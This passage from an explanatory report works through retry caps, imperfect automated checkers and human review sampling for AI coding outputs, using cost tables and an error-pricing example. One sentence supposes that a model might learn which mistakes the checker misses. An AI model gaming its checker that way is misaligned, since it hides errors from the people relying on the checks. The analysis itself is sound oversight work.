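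*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tests a policy of one attempt and at most one fresh retry on 113 coding tasks. It assumes a reliable verdict on each attempt, so false acceptances cannot occur. None of these experiments combines repeated attempts, an imperfect checker and human review. The policy costs in the running example therefore follow from assumptions that no experiment has yet tested together.

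### When costs and correlations are unknown

Teams rarely know the loss from a wrong output, and they know the correlation between failures even less often. Rough estimates can still be enough, because the best policy often stays the same over a wide range of values. In the running example, one attempt followed by human review is best for any loss between 5.1 and 16.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, recommend working out the best choice for a range of possible prices. They define the price of an error as the amount of money that would leave the user indifferent between receiving it and avoiding the error. For a medical diagnosis, they start from an average malpractice payment of about $500,000. They assume one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, two-thirds of lawsuits arising from real errors, and one error per 100 diagnoses. The expected payment per error is then

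$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333.

This price counts only what a doctor or insurer pays, and would be much higher if it included the harm to patients. If the loss is uncertain but unrelated to which outputs are wrong, a team that wants the lowest average cost can use the expected loss. For example, a loss of 4 with probability 0.8 and 34 with probability 0.2 leads to the same policy as a certain loss of 10.

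A team that doesn't know the correlation can compare how much each cap on attempts would cost in the best and worst cases it considers plausible. The table shows this comparison for the running example, assuming a person takes over when the attempts run out. Each figure is the extra cost per task compared with the best policy for that collection.

| Attempts allowed | Extra cost if every task has a rate of 0.5 | Extra cost if half have 0.9 and half 0.1 |
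|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 1.39 |

A cap of two attempts has the smallest worst case, at 0.32 per task. A simple policy is therefore to accept the first output that passes and send the task to a person after two rejections. The cap also limits spending on attempts, however strongly the failures are correlated. These estimates assume the model does not adapt its outputs to the policy, for instance by learning which mistakes the checker misses.

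The cap protects much less against a wrong estimate of the loss. If the true loss in the mixed collection is 3 instead of 10, the two-attempt policy costs 0.10 more per task than the best policy. If the true loss is 30, the two-attempt policy costs 6.0 per task, twice as much as giving every task to a person. About half of that cost comes from wrong outputs that pass on the first attempt, so lowering the cap to one attempt would only reduce the cost to 4.4.

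Before accepting passes automatically, the team should therefore have people check a sample of first-attempt passes. In the running example, about 8 in a sample of 50 would be wrong, or 16%. A sample of that size is usually enough to tell whether the error rate is below 30%, the threshold for a loss of 10. If the loss were 30, the threshold would be 10%, and accepting the passes would be a mistake. The reviewers need enough time to find mistakes that the tests miss, or the sample will make the passes look safer than they are.
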